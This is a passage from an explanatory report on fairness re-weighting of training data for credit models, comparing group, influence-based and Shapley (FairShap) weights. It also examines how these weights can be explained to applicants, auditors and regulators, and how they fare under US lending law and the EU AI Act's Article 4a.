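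The other advantage is that an auditor can compute the values without training a model. The auditor needs the training data, the reference set, k and the distance measure, but no Hessian, damping or random seed. Two experts with the same inputs will get the same weights, and the weights stay the same if the lender later replaces its decision tree with a neural network. The calculation takes only about 13 seconds for Adult's 34,189 training records. FairShap's weights are therefore easier to recompute than influence-based ones, though not as easy as weights calculated from four counts.

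Rescaling weakens the first advantage, because the axioms hold for the values but not all of them hold for the weights the lender trains with. Records with equal values still get equal weights, but a record that never changes the score gets a positive weight whenever another record has a negative value. The weights add up to the number of records rather than to the score, so they don't satisfy efficiency, the axiom that singled out the Shapley value from alternatives such as Banzhaf's. The uniqueness argument therefore doesn't apply to the weights. The weights also don't show how large the effects are. If every value were a thousand times smaller, the weights would be the same, and the record with the lowest value would still get a weight of 0.

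### Values for a model the lender doesn't use

The second advantage also has a drawback. FairShap needs no trained model because it assumes a nearest-neighbour model, so its values are exact only for that model. *FairShap*, the November 2023 version of the paper, calls this an approximation. The lender's model in the benchmark was gradient boosting, and the image experiment used a neural network, so the values were not exact for either.

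Researchers disagree about whether a record's value should depend on the learning algorithm. Arnaiz-Rodriguez and Oliver hold that it should not. Ghorbani and Zou, who introduced the data Shapley value that FairShap adapts, call such dependence "reasonable and desirable", because a record may help a logistic regression more than a neural network. The first view is defensible when the aim is to choose weights, since anyone can test whether the weights work, but Ghorbani and Zou are right when the aim is to explain what a record did to the lender's model.

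*Local Shapley* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows why the answers can differ. A nearest-neighbour model bases an applicant's prediction on the training cases closest to her, while a decision tree uses the cases in the same leaf, meaning those with the same answers to the tree's questions. Two people without savings may share a leaf even if one earns ten times as much as the other, while a nearest-neighbour model might treat them as very different. The paper's method uses information about which cases determine a prediction to calculate Shapley values for decision trees and some other models with far less retraining. A lender with a single decision tree could therefore get values for the model it uses, but it would have to do some retraining, which the nearest-neighbour approach doesn't require.

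The benchmark results may reflect this mismatch. On COMPAS, the weights designed for equalized odds left an equalized-odds gap of 0.036 by sex, while those designed for equal opportunity left one of only 0.007. If the Shapley values described gradient boosting accurately, the weights designed for a metric should usually do best on it. Another possible reason for the difference is that FairShap scores average predicted probabilities rather than decisions at a threshold.

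### Choices that change the values

A nearest-neighbour Shapley value depends on how the distance between applicants is measured. If the lender records income in euros and job history in years, a difference of 20 euros in income counts as much as a difference of 20 years in job history. Recording income in thousands of euros would change the neighbours, and so the weights, without changing any fact about the applicants. The lender would have to justify its units or its method of standardising the variables.

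Shapley values also depend on the score chosen for an empty dataset. Wang and Jia prefer to use the accuracy of a random guess, which is 1/2 with two classes. In the three-case example, this changes the values from 5/6, −1/6 and 1/3 to 2/3, −1/3 and 1/6. A case worth 0.1 before the change would have a negative value after it, and so would look harmful. FairShap's rescaling cancels this particular shift, so the weights would still be 2, 0 and 1, but the choice of score would undermine an expert's testimony about the sign of a value.

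*Semivalue-based data valuation is arbitrary and gameable* (Diehl and Wilson, 2025) argues that small, reasonable changes to the score can substantially shift Shapley values and related measures, and that people can exploit this with little effort to move value from some records to others. It concludes that whoever uses such values has to justify the choices behind them. For FairShap, the choice of reference set is an obvious one to check. When Arnaiz-Rodriguez and Oliver used smaller reference sets, average results stayed stable but individual results varied more, which would give a lender more room to pick a favourable set.

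Routine data cleaning can also change the values. Naggita and LaChance (2025), in *A case for data valuation transparency via DValCards*, removed some entries from nine datasets and handled the gaps in 12 ways, such as filling in the average or dropping incomplete rows. Any two ways produced significantly different rankings of the records, and even the values of records with no missing entries changed. In one comparison, the rank correlation was only 0.32. The study tested estimated Shapley values and similar scores for accuracy, not FairShap's values. But filling a gap also changes the distances that FairShap uses, so FairShap is probably sensitive to it too.

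Naggita and LaChance also found that deleting the German Credit records with the lowest accuracy values tended to reduce the share of women. So a lender would tell a regulator little about fairness by saying it had "used Shapley values" without naming the score. Naggita and LaChance propose a standard card that documents the data, the cleaning, the algorithm, the score and the intended use. On their sample card, they warn readers not to use its values to select data, because the model became less accurate.

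Finally, the values of single records are a poor guide to how a group of records will work together, because efficiency guarantees the sum of the values only for the complete dataset. In the three-case example, the values of cases 1 and 3 add up to 7/6, although a model trained on both can score at most 1. The values of cases 2 and 3 add up to 1/6, but a model trained on those two misclassifies the applicant and scores 0.

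*Is Data Shapley Not Better than Random in Data Selection?* (Tian, Fan and colleagues, 2026) explains why this can make choosing the records with the highest values no better than choosing at random. Two records may have equal values because one helps with young applicants and the other with old ones. A lender that already has plenty of the first kind needs the second, but the values don't distinguish them. Tian and colleagues get better selections by calculating separate values for each person in the reference set and giving less credit for help that the chosen records already provide. FairShap also calculates these separate values, but then averages them into one number per record. An auditor who wants to know whom case 212 helped should therefore ask for the separate values.

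## Who can understand and use each kind of explanation?

An auditor has to know what a reference set is before asking for FairShap's separate values. Most refused applicants don't know this, and they want different information. The table compares what the three kinds of weights offer a reader, based on how the methods work rather than on tests with readers.

| | Group weights | Influence-based weights | Shapley weights (FairShap) |
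|---|---|---|---|
| What the lender discloses | Four counts and a formula | A score for each record, the settings, and the rule that turned scores into weights | A value for each record, the fairness metric, k and the distance measure |
| Can a reader recompute the weights without the model? | Yes, from the counts | No, because the formula starts from a trained model | Yes, with the training records and the reference set |
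| Do the weights say anything about the reader's own case? | No | No, though the same formula can estimate which past cases affected her score | No, though the same method can value past cases for her application, assuming a nearest-neighbour model |
| Does the explanation expose other people's records? | Only if a group is tiny | Yes, if the reader wants to check a score | Yes, if the reader wants to check a value |

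A **refused applicant** gains little from any of the weights. She could learn from the four counts how often officers approved women in the past, which might make her suspect discrimination, but not why the lender refused her. The CJEU requires an explanation she can follow, and a short letter about her debts comes much closer to that.

The applicant might still want to know whether the lender would have approved her without the re-weighting. The lender can find out by training a second model without weights and running her application through both. With a neural network, it would have to repeat this several times. The comparison works for all three kinds of weights, and she doesn't have to understand any of them.

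A **supervisory authority** can check group weights in minutes if it trusts the counts. To check the other two kinds, it needs the lender's records, and for influence-based weights it also needs the model and the code. It may have the power to demand all of this, but it also needs staff who can run the calculation.

A **developer or expert witness** looking for suspicious records can't use group weights to find them, because every approved woman has the same weight. Influence scores and Shapley values can rank the records, within the accuracy limits described earlier.

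### What practitioners want to know about training data

Nguyen, Kortukov and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Practitioner Perspectives On Training Data Attribution Explanations*, interviewed ten people who worked with machine learning in fields such as healthcare and recruitment. Six built models and four used them. None were familiar with explanations that trace a model's behaviour to its training records.

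The users mostly didn't know what data their systems had learned from. A doctor was curious about it but called it "a luxury", because looking at training data takes time. The developers cared much more, since they blamed bad data for most faults in their models. One developer of healthcare models doubted that a single record would be informative in a large dataset and wanted to see relevant data at a "collection level".

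A follow-up survey supports that developer's view. In *Towards User-Focused Research in Training Data Attribution for Human-Centered Explainable AI*, Nguyen, Bertram and colleagues (2024) gave 31 people who had built models two imaginary debugging tasks, one for a bird-identification app and one for a credit-scoring app. Each task showed a case that the model had got wrong. Participants then chose what they wanted to know about the training data. They could see the effect of removing records, changing their labels or counting them ten times, and they could ask for one to ten records.

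Nobody chose to see just one record in either task. In the credit task, 61 per cent chose ten, the most the software allowed, and some of them might have wanted more. Of the 31 people, thirteen asked for the effect of removing records, thirteen for the effect of giving them extra weight, and five for the effect of changing their labels. These differences were too small to establish a general preference. People's choices depended on what they thought had gone wrong. For example, someone who suspects that the data contain too few examples of one kind will want to add more.

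The researchers recruited some participants through their own contacts, and the tasks concerned wrong predictions, not gaps between groups. Some participants tried every option and submitted the one that improved the model most. Still, even people who build models preferred to look at several records together, so pointing to a single record, such as record 87, may not be a good way to explain a fairness gap. The study did not ask refused applicants, lawyers or regulators.

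### How explanations change judgements of fairness

Lay people did take part in an experiment by Dodge, Liao and colleagues (2019), described in *Explaining Models*. They recruited 160 crowdworkers in the United States and showed each of them six defendants from the COMPAS data, with a simple model's prediction of whether the defendant would reoffend. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that the software had made the prediction fairly. Each participant saw one of four styles of explanation:

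- **Feature weights:** plus and minus signs show how much each characteristic raises or lowers the predicted risk. (The paper calls this style "influence", but it has nothing to do with influence functions.)
- **Group rates:** the share of people in each category who reoffended, such as 58 per cent of those aged 18 to 29.
- **Sensitivity:** the changes to the defendant's details that would reverse the prediction.
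- **Cases:** the number of people in the training data with identical details, and the share of them who reoffended.

The case style most resembles an explanation by training records. Participants rated it less fair than feature weights and group rates, though the differences were not statistically significant (p = 0.06 and 0.08). Some complained that it explained little about how the software reached its result. One thought it unfair to compare a defendant with "only 22 other identical individuals", of whom little more than half had reoffended.

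That complaint had some basis. In 16 per cent of the test cases, fewer than half of the identical people had the outcome the model predicted, so the explanation contradicted the prediction it was supposed to justify.

The sensitivity style was best at revealing cases where a different race would have reversed the prediction. But it lowered the ratings only among participants who already thought using race was unfair. About a third of participants thought using race was fair or were neutral.

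Dodge and colleagues trained a second model on data they had altered to reduce racial bias, and the participants who saw this model rated it fairer. The researchers changed the defendants' features rather than re-weighting the data, but the result still suggests that an explanation of ordinary decisions can convey the effect of a fairness method to people who know nothing about the method.

The ratings measure whether people accept a prediction, not whether they understand it. Feature weights made the software seem fairer mainly to people who already trusted machine learning. In the 2023 interviews, one developer valued explanations because they helped win over customers. A lender could therefore choose the style of explanation that makes its decisions look fairest, and a high rating wouldn't show that applicants knew why it had refused them.

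### Patterns instead of single records

Gopher, a system by Pradhan, Zhu and colleagues (2022), presented in *Interpretable Data-Based Explanations for Fairness Debugging*, offers what the developers in the survey asked for. It describes groups of training records in words, such as "women aged 45 or over", and estimates how much of a model's fairness gap each group accounts for. The paper calls this share the group's responsibility. If F is the gap on test data, θ̂ the original model and θ̂₋ₛ the model trained without the group S, then

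$$R(S) = \frac{F(\hat\theta) - F(\hat\theta_{-S})}{F(\hat\theta)}$$

If removing a group shrinks the gap from 20 points to 9, its responsibility is 0.55. The number of possible descriptions is enormous, so Gopher builds them up gradually:

1. List every single condition, such as "aged 45 or over", and drop those that cover too few records (less than 5 per cent in the main experiments).
2. Combine conditions into longer patterns. Keep a combination only if it covers enough records and has a higher responsibility than each of the two patterns that formed it.
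3. Divide each pattern's responsibility by the share of records it covers, and rank the patterns by the result.
4. Work down the ranking, skipping any pattern that overlaps too much with one already chosen.

Retraining a model for every candidate would take too long, so the search uses an influence function that allows for interactions between records. Pradhan and colleagues then retrained the model without each of the top groups to measure the real effect. On German Credit, the search took 18 seconds. The logistic regression favoured older applicants, and these were the top three patterns:

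| Pattern | Share of records | Reduction in the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 45 or over, female | 5.0% | 55.2% |
| Aged 45 or over, male, repaid all past credit on time | 6.3% | 35.8% |
| No co-debtor, 1–4 years in job, instalment rate of 4%, 2 years at address | 5.1% | 14.8% |

The first line is far easier to read than a list of record numbers. Pradhan and colleagues looked at the records behind the top patterns and found mostly older people labelled as good risks. Without these records, the training data links age to repayment less strongly. That doesn't show that the labels were wrong, since these people may have repaid their loans.

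The word "female" is also a problem, because the borrowers' sex can't be determined from the German Credit data. An authority that relied on the top pattern would have a clear description but couldn't tell which borrowers fit it.

The ranking rule can also leave out the most useful explanation. The Adult data record household income for married people, and include more married men than married women. Removing all married people would eliminate almost the entire gap between men and women, which points to this flaw in the data. But the pattern covers about 47 per cent of the records, so it ranked too low to appear among the top results.

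Pradhan and colleagues compared Gopher with a simpler method that groups records by fitting a decision tree to their individual influence scores. On the German Credit dataset, the simpler method gave entirely different trees depending on which of two standard software libraries was used to train the model. An expert who presents patterns in court should therefore repeat the search with other software and thresholds.

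### What if a record had been different?

Influence scores usually describe what would happen if a record disappeared. Yao and Liu (2023), in *On the Cause of Unfairness*, ask instead what would happen if its label, protected attribute or another feature had been different. They call the answer concept influence. To estimate it, they replace the record z with an altered version z′. In terms of the influence score I_f from the earlier derivation, the gap shrinks by about

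$$\frac{1}{n}\left(I_f(z) - I_f(z')\right)$$

Suppose record 87, the old refusal, widens the gap by 0.04 points, but would narrow it by 0.03 points if it showed an approval instead. The lender could say that the gap would be about 0.07 points smaller if the officer had approved this woman. Most readers will find that easier to follow than a statement about deleting her file, because it concerns a decision that someone made.

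A protected attribute is harder to change than a label, because if the woman in record 87 had been a man, her job history and income might have been different too. Yao and Liu train a neural network to turn women's records into realistic men's records while changing them as little as possible. The original model then labels the new records.

The result is partly a guess. The network learns which features go with being male in the data, not how this woman's life would have gone had she been a man, and the new label comes from the model whose fairness is in question. Yao and Liu say that their method is not causal inference. An expert would be taking a risk by using it to tell a court what the officer would have decided if this applicant had been a man.

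To test the scores, Yao and Liu replaced the highest-scoring records with their altered versions and retrained the model. They used COMPAS, Adult, a set of celebrity photographs and a small artificial dataset. Demographic parity, equal opportunity and equalized odds all improved. Changing labels worked very well on the real datasets but not on the artificial one, where all the labels were correct. It became more effective there when they added errors to the labels.

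They take this as a sign that wrong labels contribute to unfairness. The result is consistent with that, but a developer can also narrow a gap by changing correct labels. In another test, they deliberately corrupted labels in the Adult dataset, and selecting labels by score found the corrupted ones far more often than random selection did, so a high score is a good reason to review an old file.

### The smallest set of cases that would reverse a decision

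Gopher and concept influence explain a gap between groups. An applicant who wants to contest her own refusal might get more from *How Many and Which Training Points Would Need to be Removed* (Yang, Jain and Wallace, 2023), which looks for the smallest set of training records whose removal would reverse one prediction. If she could show that those records were wrong or irrelevant, she would have an argument against the decision.

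The basic method estimates how much removing each record would change the prediction, then adds up the largest changes until they would move the prediction across the threshold. Suppose the model gives an applicant a 46 per cent chance of repaying, and the lender requires 50. If removing three old refusals would raise her chance by 2, 1.5 and 1 points, bringing it to 50.5 per cent, those three records form the set. A second version updates the model after each pass and looks for a smaller set within the first.

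Yang, Jain and Wallace tested this on five kinds of text, using logistic regression with a penalty on large parameters. The table shows the second version's results for models based on word counts.

| | Training texts | Predictions with a set found | Predictions reversed after retraining | Average size of set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 6,920 | 78% | 78% | 151 |
| Student essays | 11,678 | 12% | 11% | 134 |
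| Emotions | 9,025 | 91% | 91% | 345 |
| Hate speech | 9,632 | 67% | 60% | 415 |
| Tweets | 18,000 | 99% | 91% | 177 |

Many sets were small despite the higher averages, and a few contained only one text. One student's essay about a cyclist deserved an A, but the model didn't give it one. The model would have given it the A if the training data had not included one essay about the mood of a memoir. The student could reasonably object that the memoir essay had nothing to do with cycling.

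The method was less dependable when the models used features from the language model BERT. For tweets, it found a set for 90 per cent of predictions, but retraining without it reversed only 68 per cent. Anyone relying on a set should therefore check it first by retraining the model without it.

A lender can still raise good objections to a set of records that passes this test. The method selects records for their large effect, not because they are mistaken, and it can reverse correct predictions as well as wrong ones. Several sets may each reverse the same refusal, so the applicant and the lender could each pick the one that suits them. For some models, the set may also depend on the random seed. Yang, Jain and Wallace acknowledge all of these problems except that the two sides could pick different sets, which follows from their point that more than one set can exist.

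An applicant may also misread such an explanation. If her refusal letter says that three past cases decided the outcome, she might assume those people resembled her or that the lender made errors in their files. To guard against this, the lender could attach a note like the explanation cards that Günther and colleagues propose for counterfactuals.

Knowing how many training records must be removed to reverse a prediction is useful on its own. Yang, Jain and Wallace found that removing a small number of records would reverse some predictions the model had made with confidence. A lender could have a loan officer review refusals like these without first deciding whether the old records were wrong.

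### Other people's records

Yang, Jain and Wallace quote a film review from a model's training data. Removing that one review would have reversed one of the model's predictions. A lender that explained a decision this way, using loan records, would send the applicant other people's incomes, debts and loan decisions. Removing the names may not hide who those people are, because an applicant in a small town might easily recognise a 58-year-old dentist who borrowed money for a boat.

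The case style in the experiment by Dodge and colleagues carries a similar risk. If the training data contained people identical to the defendant, the software showed only how many there were and what share reoffended. If it contained none, the software showed the features and outcome of the most similar person. This design probably exposes people with unusual records the most, since there are few others to group with them in a percentage.

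Patterns reveal less, because each one covers many people. If each pattern must cover at least 5 per cent of a dataset, a pattern in a dataset of 1,000 borrowers describes at least 50 of them. But if all 50 had defaulted, anyone who knew that a neighbour was among them would learn that the neighbour had defaulted. The lender would therefore have to check the mix of outcomes in a pattern, as well as its size, before disclosing it. The counts behind group weights would need the same check, because if only one person from a small ethnic group had applied, the counts would reveal the decision on that application.

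The lender could tell the applicant only how many records are in the removal set. "Your refusal depended on three of our 10,000 past cases" reveals nobody's data but shows her that the decision was fragile. She can't argue that the three cases are irrelevant without seeing them, but an authority or a court could examine them for her. The CJEU has already provided for this when an explanation would disclose other people's data.

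## Is it lawful to weight training data by race or sex, and what record must be kept?

Case 212 has a weight of 1.6 because the officers approved women less often than applicants in general. An approved man with the same income, debts and job history gets a weight of 0.80, and his sex is the only reason for the difference. The simpler the explanation of a weight, the more clearly it shows that the weight was based on a protected attribute. This can create a legal difficulty, because American and European law both restrict treating people differently because of such an attribute.

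The attribute is harder to see with influence-based weights. If sex isn't one of the features, two records that differ only in sex get the same score. But the lender still instructed its program to shrink the gap between men and women. To prove that the lender acted because of sex, someone would need the code or the design documents instead of a table of four weights. A court could still reach the same legal conclusion from that evidence.

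### The objection from *Ricci*

In the United States, the objection to weighting training data by race or sex is that it is disparate treatment. This objection draws on *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). New Haven had thrown out the results of firefighter promotion exams because white candidates had done much better than black and Hispanic ones, and the city feared a disparate-impact suit. The Supreme Court held that this unlawfully discriminated against the candidates who had done well, and that an employer could take such a step only with strong evidence that it would otherwise be liable for disparate impact. In *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023), the Court ruled against the use of race in university admissions.

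The CFPB relied on both cases in its 2026 rule for lenders. It quotes Justice Antonin Scalia, who wrote separately in *Ricci* that disparate-impact rules "place a racial thumb on the scales" because they push employers to look at racial outcomes and then act on them. The CFPB adds that a lender worried about disparate impact may balance its outcomes by treating similar people differently, which the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection forbids. That guarantee doesn't bind private lenders, but the Equal Credit Opportunity Act bans them from discriminating based on sex or race in any aspect of a credit transaction.

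Someone suing the lender could apply the same reasoning to its weights. If the model learns from the weighted data, some men near the threshold will probably lose loans they would have got. Several commenters on the CFPB's proposal answered that credit, unlike university places, isn't zero-sum. That may be true of lending in general, but it is a poor defence of these weights. They keep the overall approval rate constant, so in the weighted data women gain 7.2 approvals and men lose 7.2.

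### The reply that weights correct a measurement

Defenders of re-weighting can reply that it corrects a measurement error in the training data before the lender judges any applicant. If loan officers refused women they would have approved had they been men, the old labels understate how many women deserved loans, and the weights reduce that error.

*Ricci* leaves room for this reply. New Haven discarded the exam results after the candidates had studied for the exam and taken it. The majority said an employer may consider, before giving a test, how to design it so that people of every race have a fair chance. A lender that re-weights its data before using the model is arguably still designing the test, since no applicant yet has a score for the lender to take away.

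The attribute may also be absent from the finished model's inputs. If the lender leaves sex out of the features, a man and a woman with identical files get the same answer, whereas separate approval thresholds for men and women could give them different answers.

Legal scholars disagree about how far *Ricci* reaches. Kroll and colleagues, who proposed cryptographic commitments for algorithms, argued from the case that fairness should be built in from the start, because correcting an algorithm's results afterwards might be disparate treatment. Law professor Pauline Kim replied in *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination* (2017) that an organisation may also audit a working algorithm and change it for future cases. In *Race-Aware Algorithms* (2022), Kim argues that taking race into account while building a model does not always discriminate against white people, so courts should examine each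 technique separately. These works predate the 2023 ruling on admissions. Alison Somin, whose 2024 article the CFPB cites, challenges disparate-impact liability itself on constitutional grounds. If courts agreed, lenders could no longer cite the risk of such liability as a reason for re-weighting.

The "measurement" reply is strongest when the label is an officer's verdict, the lender has evidence that the officers were biased, and the model doesn't use sex. It is far weaker when the label is repayment and the records are accurate. The lender is then re-weighting correct data to reach a target, although it could still say that the data leave out everyone it refused. The reply is also much weaker if the model uses sex as an input. In the special case that Ionescu and colleagues analysed, the lender's weights would lower every man's odds of approval.

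*Ricci* and the Harvard case concerned exams and university places, not training weights, so neither settles the matter.

### What changed in 2025 and 2026

Executive Order 14281, which President Trump signed on 23 April 2025, made it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as possible. Crowell & Moring's *President Trump Issues Executive Order Deprioritizing Disparate Impact Theory of Discrimination* (2025) quotes the order's reasoning that such liability "all but requires individuals and businesses to consider race". According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Landmark Order to Restore Equality of Opportunity* (2025), agencies must give such cases low priority and review those already under way. The Attorney General must also repeal or amend the disparate-impact regulations under Title VI, the law on race discrimination in federally funded programmes.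 But a president can't repeal a statute by order, and private plaintiffs can still sue where a statute allows it.

The CFPB carried out this policy for credit in April 2026 by removing the effects test from Regulation B. The new official commentary may matter more for re-weighting than the deletion does. Under it, the Act prohibits neutral practices only if their criteria "function as proxies for protected characteristics" and were designed or applied to advantage or disadvantage people based on those characteristics.

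A man refused by the re-weighted model could rely on the word "advantage". Suppose the new model penalises part-time work less, and the lender wanted this because many women work part-time. He could argue that the lender used part-time work as a proxy for sex to favour women. The lender could answer that part-time men benefit too, and that it only removed a distortion its officers had introduced. Because the test is about intention, the outcome would probably depend on the lender's own files. The same test would apply to influence-based weights, however hard they are to interpret.

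The rule may also have removed a defence. In *Ricci*, the Court would have accepted strong evidence of impending disparate-impact liability as a justification. A lender making a car loan or issuing a credit card can't cite such liability under Regulation B while the new rule stands, though it may be able to cite liability under state law.

Some lenders do not know whether they may still measure the gap between groups. Regulation B generally stops lenders from asking about race or sex, with exceptions such as mortgages, so many estimate these attributes from names and addresses. Industry groups asked the CFPB to confirm that lenders could continue this "proxy analysis". In its Federal Register notice, the CFPB neither permitted nor forbade it, because it considered the necessary guidance too detailed for a regulation.

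The rule also narrowed the exception for special purpose credit programmes, which let lenders reserve loans for people who would otherwise struggle to get them and define that group by race or sex. NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*, an article by a consumer group that opposes the rule, says for-profit lenders may no longer use race, colour, national origin or sex to define the group. A for-profit lender therefore can't rely on this exception to defend weights based on race or sex. The requirements for non-profit programmes have not changed. *Federal agencies reverse Biden-era credit guidance* (Volkova, 2026) reports that seven agencies then withdrew 2022 guidance that had encouraged lenders to offer these programmes.

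The Act lets a lender use a statistically sound scoring system that considers age, so weights based on age are probably easier to defend than weights based on sex.

### Where disparate impact still counts

Other laws still give organisations a reason to look for disparate impact and reduce it.

| Area | Is there still disparate-impact liability? | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Mortgages, home equity and home improvement loans | Yes, under the Fair Housing Act | The federal housing department proposed in January 2026 to repeal its own regulation on the subject |
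| Employment | Yes, under federal laws on race, sex and age discrimination | Federal agencies have orders to give these cases low priority |
| Other consumer credit, federal law | No, according to the CFPB | Two lawsuits challenge the rule |
| Other consumer credit, state law | In some states | The federal government may argue that federal law overrides state law |

Repealing the housing regulation would not end the liability, because the Supreme Court held in 2015 that the Fair Housing Act itself imposes it. Federal law has also barred employers since 1991 from adjusting employment test scores, or using different pass marks, by race or sex. An employer that re-weighted data for a hiring model would have to argue that changing how a model learns to score applicants is different from adjusting their test scores.

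NCLC names California, Illinois, Massachusetts, New Jersey and New York as states with strong laws on credit discrimination. New York's financial regulator has reminded lenders that a disparate impact may be unlawful there. The 2025 executive order tells the Attorney General to examine whether federal law overrides state rules (National Association of Realtors, *Executive Order Targets Disparate Impact Liability*). Federal enforcement has also weakened. *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* (Berry, 2026) reports that the Federal Trade Commission stopped bringing disparate-impact claims in August 2026.

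Four organisations filed the first challenge to the CFPB's rule in Washington on 27 May. One of them, SolasAI, sells software that detects and reduces bias in credit models. The National Fair Housing Alliance's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) says that SolasAI and the other consultancy among the plaintiffs have lost work because lenders are changing their operations in response to the rule. The complaint also argues that the Act bans discrimination "on the basis of" sex and race, words the Supreme Court used when it recognised disparate impact in employment in 1971. The CFPB replies that the Act has no wording about effects, such as the Fair Housing Act's ban on making a home "otherwise" unavailable.

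Consumer Finance Monitor (2026) reports that the plaintiffs did not ask the judge to suspend the rule, and that both sides will file arguments until 12 January 2027. It predicts an appeal whoever wins, and says the Supreme Court may well side with the CFPB. The second suit, which Rouzer describes, is before a federal court in Massachusetts and challenges the same three changes: disparate impact, special purpose programmes, and discouraging people from applying. Lenders must follow the new rule in the meantime. A win for the plaintiffs would restore a reason to re-weight, but it would not prove that the weights are lawful, because the ban on disparate treatment would remain.

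### What Article 4a permits in Europe

In European law, the first question is instead whether the lender may hold the attribute at all. With limited exceptions, the GDPR prohibits using "special categories" of personal data, which include racial or ethnic origin, health, religion and sexual orientation, but not sex or age. Under the GDPR, a lender therefore needs an exception to weight by ethnic origin but only an ordinary legal basis to weight by sex.

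Article 4a of the AI Act can allow organisations to process sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, to detect and correct bias. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which inserted the article, has been in force since 27 July 2026. The previous provision covered only providers of high-risk systems. Article 4a also covers organisations that use those systems, and the providers and users of other AI systems and models. Both the vendor that builds a credit model and the bank that buys it can therefore test it for ethnic bias.

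The use of the data must be strictly necessary for finding or correcting bias. The organisation must also meet these conditions:

- No other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would do the job effectively.
- It limits re-use of the data and protects them with up-to-date security, including pseudonymisation.
- Only authorised people have access, and it documents that access.
- It does not send the data to other parties or let them see the data.
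- It deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
- Its records of processing explain why it needed the data and why other data would not have been enough.

The permission took effect before the corresponding duty. Providers of high-risk credit models do not have to look for and correct harmful bias until December 2027, and according to the regulation's preamble, the permission's earlier start lets them prepare. For everyone else, Article 4a creates no duty to look for bias.

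The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, and the European Data Protection Supervisor gave a joint opinion on the draft on 20 January 2026. They wanted legislators to keep the test of strict necessity and to limit the wider permission to cases where bias could do serious harm. The European Union text largely reflects this, applying the "strictly necessary" test to every user and limiting the wider permission to biases likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination.

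Group re-weighting, the simplest method, could be hard to justify as strictly necessary because it needs the ethnic origin of everyone in the training data, perhaps 10,000 people. Influence-based methods and FairShap can work with that information for the reference set alone, perhaps 2,000 people. A data protection authority could ask why the lender collected the other 8,000 entries. The lender could answer that group weights are easier to check, but Article 4a doesn't mention that advantage.

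Article 4a settles only whether the lender may use the data, so a refused applicant from the majority group could still claim that the weights discriminated directly. The lender could reply that the AI Act requires providers to mitigate bias, and that EU equality law lets member states allow measures to compensate for disadvantages linked to race or sex. Whether this defence succeeds may depend on national law.

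### When deletion makes an audit impossible

An auditor wants to recompute the weights, possibly years later, but Article 4a requires the lender to delete the attribute used to produce them. The article doesn't mention weights, so we can only infer what remains after deletion from how each method works.

Suppose the lender weights by ethnic origin, and the counts are the same as before, with 60 applicants from the majority and 40 from a minority. After deleting the attribute, the lender can keep the four counts (36, 24, 12 and 28), from which anyone can recompute the four weights. But it probably can't keep the weight on each record, because every record with a weight of 1.60 or 0.74 belongs to a minority applicant, and the weights would therefore reveal the ethnic origin it was supposed to delete. Without the weight on each record, the auditor can learn that case 212, an approval, had a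 weight of either 0.80 or 1.60, but not which.

Influence scores depend on the attribute through the gap on the reference set. If the lender deletes the attribute and keeps nothing else, nobody can recompute the scores. The lender could avoid this by saving one list of numbers, H⁻¹∇f, which combines the model's curvature with the slope of the gap. The list has one number for each parameter, regardless of how many people are in the reference set.

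Take a model with two parameters, and suppose the saved numbers are 10 and −4. If the slopes of record 87's loss are −0.3 and 0.25, its influence on the gap is

$$-\big(10 \times (-0.3) + (-4) \times 0.25\big) = 4$$

Dividing by 10,000 training records gives 0.0004, or the 0.04 percentage points from the earlier example. An auditor can repeat this for every training record without knowing anyone's ethnic origin, as long as the model doesn't use it as a feature.

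FairShap has no equally short summary. Each value depends on which people in the reference set belong to which group, so an auditor can't recompute the values once the lender has deleted that information. Keeping the finished values may also be risky. Anyone with the training records and the reference set can calculate everything in the formula except the groups, which leaves one equation per training record. On Adult, that is 34,189 equations for about 7,300 people whose groups are unknown, so it may be possible to work out who belongs to which group. The lender could prevent this by deleting the reference set too, but then nobody could check the values.

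| | What the lender could keep | Can an auditor recompute the weights? |
|---|---|---|
| Group weights | The four counts | Yes, but not match them to records |
| Influence-based weights | The saved list, the model, the training records and the weighting rule | Yes, if the lender saved the list in time |
| FairShap | The values, if they don't reveal the attribute | No |

Recomputing the weights doesn't show that the saved figures were right, because if the lender miscounted minority approvals, the same wrong counts will produce the same wrong weights. Someone therefore has to check the figures before the data is deleted, and Article 4a makes this difficult by keeping other parties away from the data. It isn't clear whether an auditor under contract to the lender counts as another party. The zero-knowledge proofs that Kroll and colleagues suggest might help, because the lender could prove before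 deletion that its four counts matched the data it had committed to, and keep the proof.

The deadline is also vague. A lender could say it is still correcting the bias as long as it keeps retraining the model, while an authority could say the correction ended when the lender put the first corrected model into use. The lender should set a retention period in advance, because it must delete the data when that period ends, even if the correction isn't finished.

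### What a developer could keep

Data on sex and age are easier to keep in Europe because the Article 4a deadline does not apply to them, although the GDPR still forbids keeping personal data longer than necessary. A lender could probably justify keeping the sex column while it uses the model and people can still challenge its decisions.

In the United States, Regulation B instead sets a minimum period: lenders must keep consumer credit applications, and the information used to assess them, for at least 25 months after telling the applicant the result, and for longer if they know of an investigation or lawsuit. It does not require a separate file on training weights. But a lender that re-weights its data should expect a court to ask why, and it will struggle to show that it was correcting biased labels if it kept no evidence of the bias.

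In the EU, a provider must keep the technical documentation for a high-risk system for ten years, once that duty applies. That is likely to be long after it has deleted any data on ethnic origin. A developer that used such data could probably keep the following, provided that no figure describes so few people that it identifies them:

- the evidence of bias, such as approval rates by group and the results of a review of old refusals
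- the reasons for using ethnic data and for rejecting synthetic or anonymised data, which Article 4a requires it to record
- the fairness metric and the reason for choosing it
- the four counts and the formula, for group weights
- the saved list of numbers, the model, the damping and the rule that turned scores into weights, for influence-based weights
- the code, software versions, random seeds and stopping point
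- the results for each group before and after re-weighting, on data that played no part in choosing the weights
- a signed statement from a member of staff who recomputed the weights before deletion
- the log of who had access to the ethnic data, and the date on which the developer deleted them, along with any column of weights that would reveal them.
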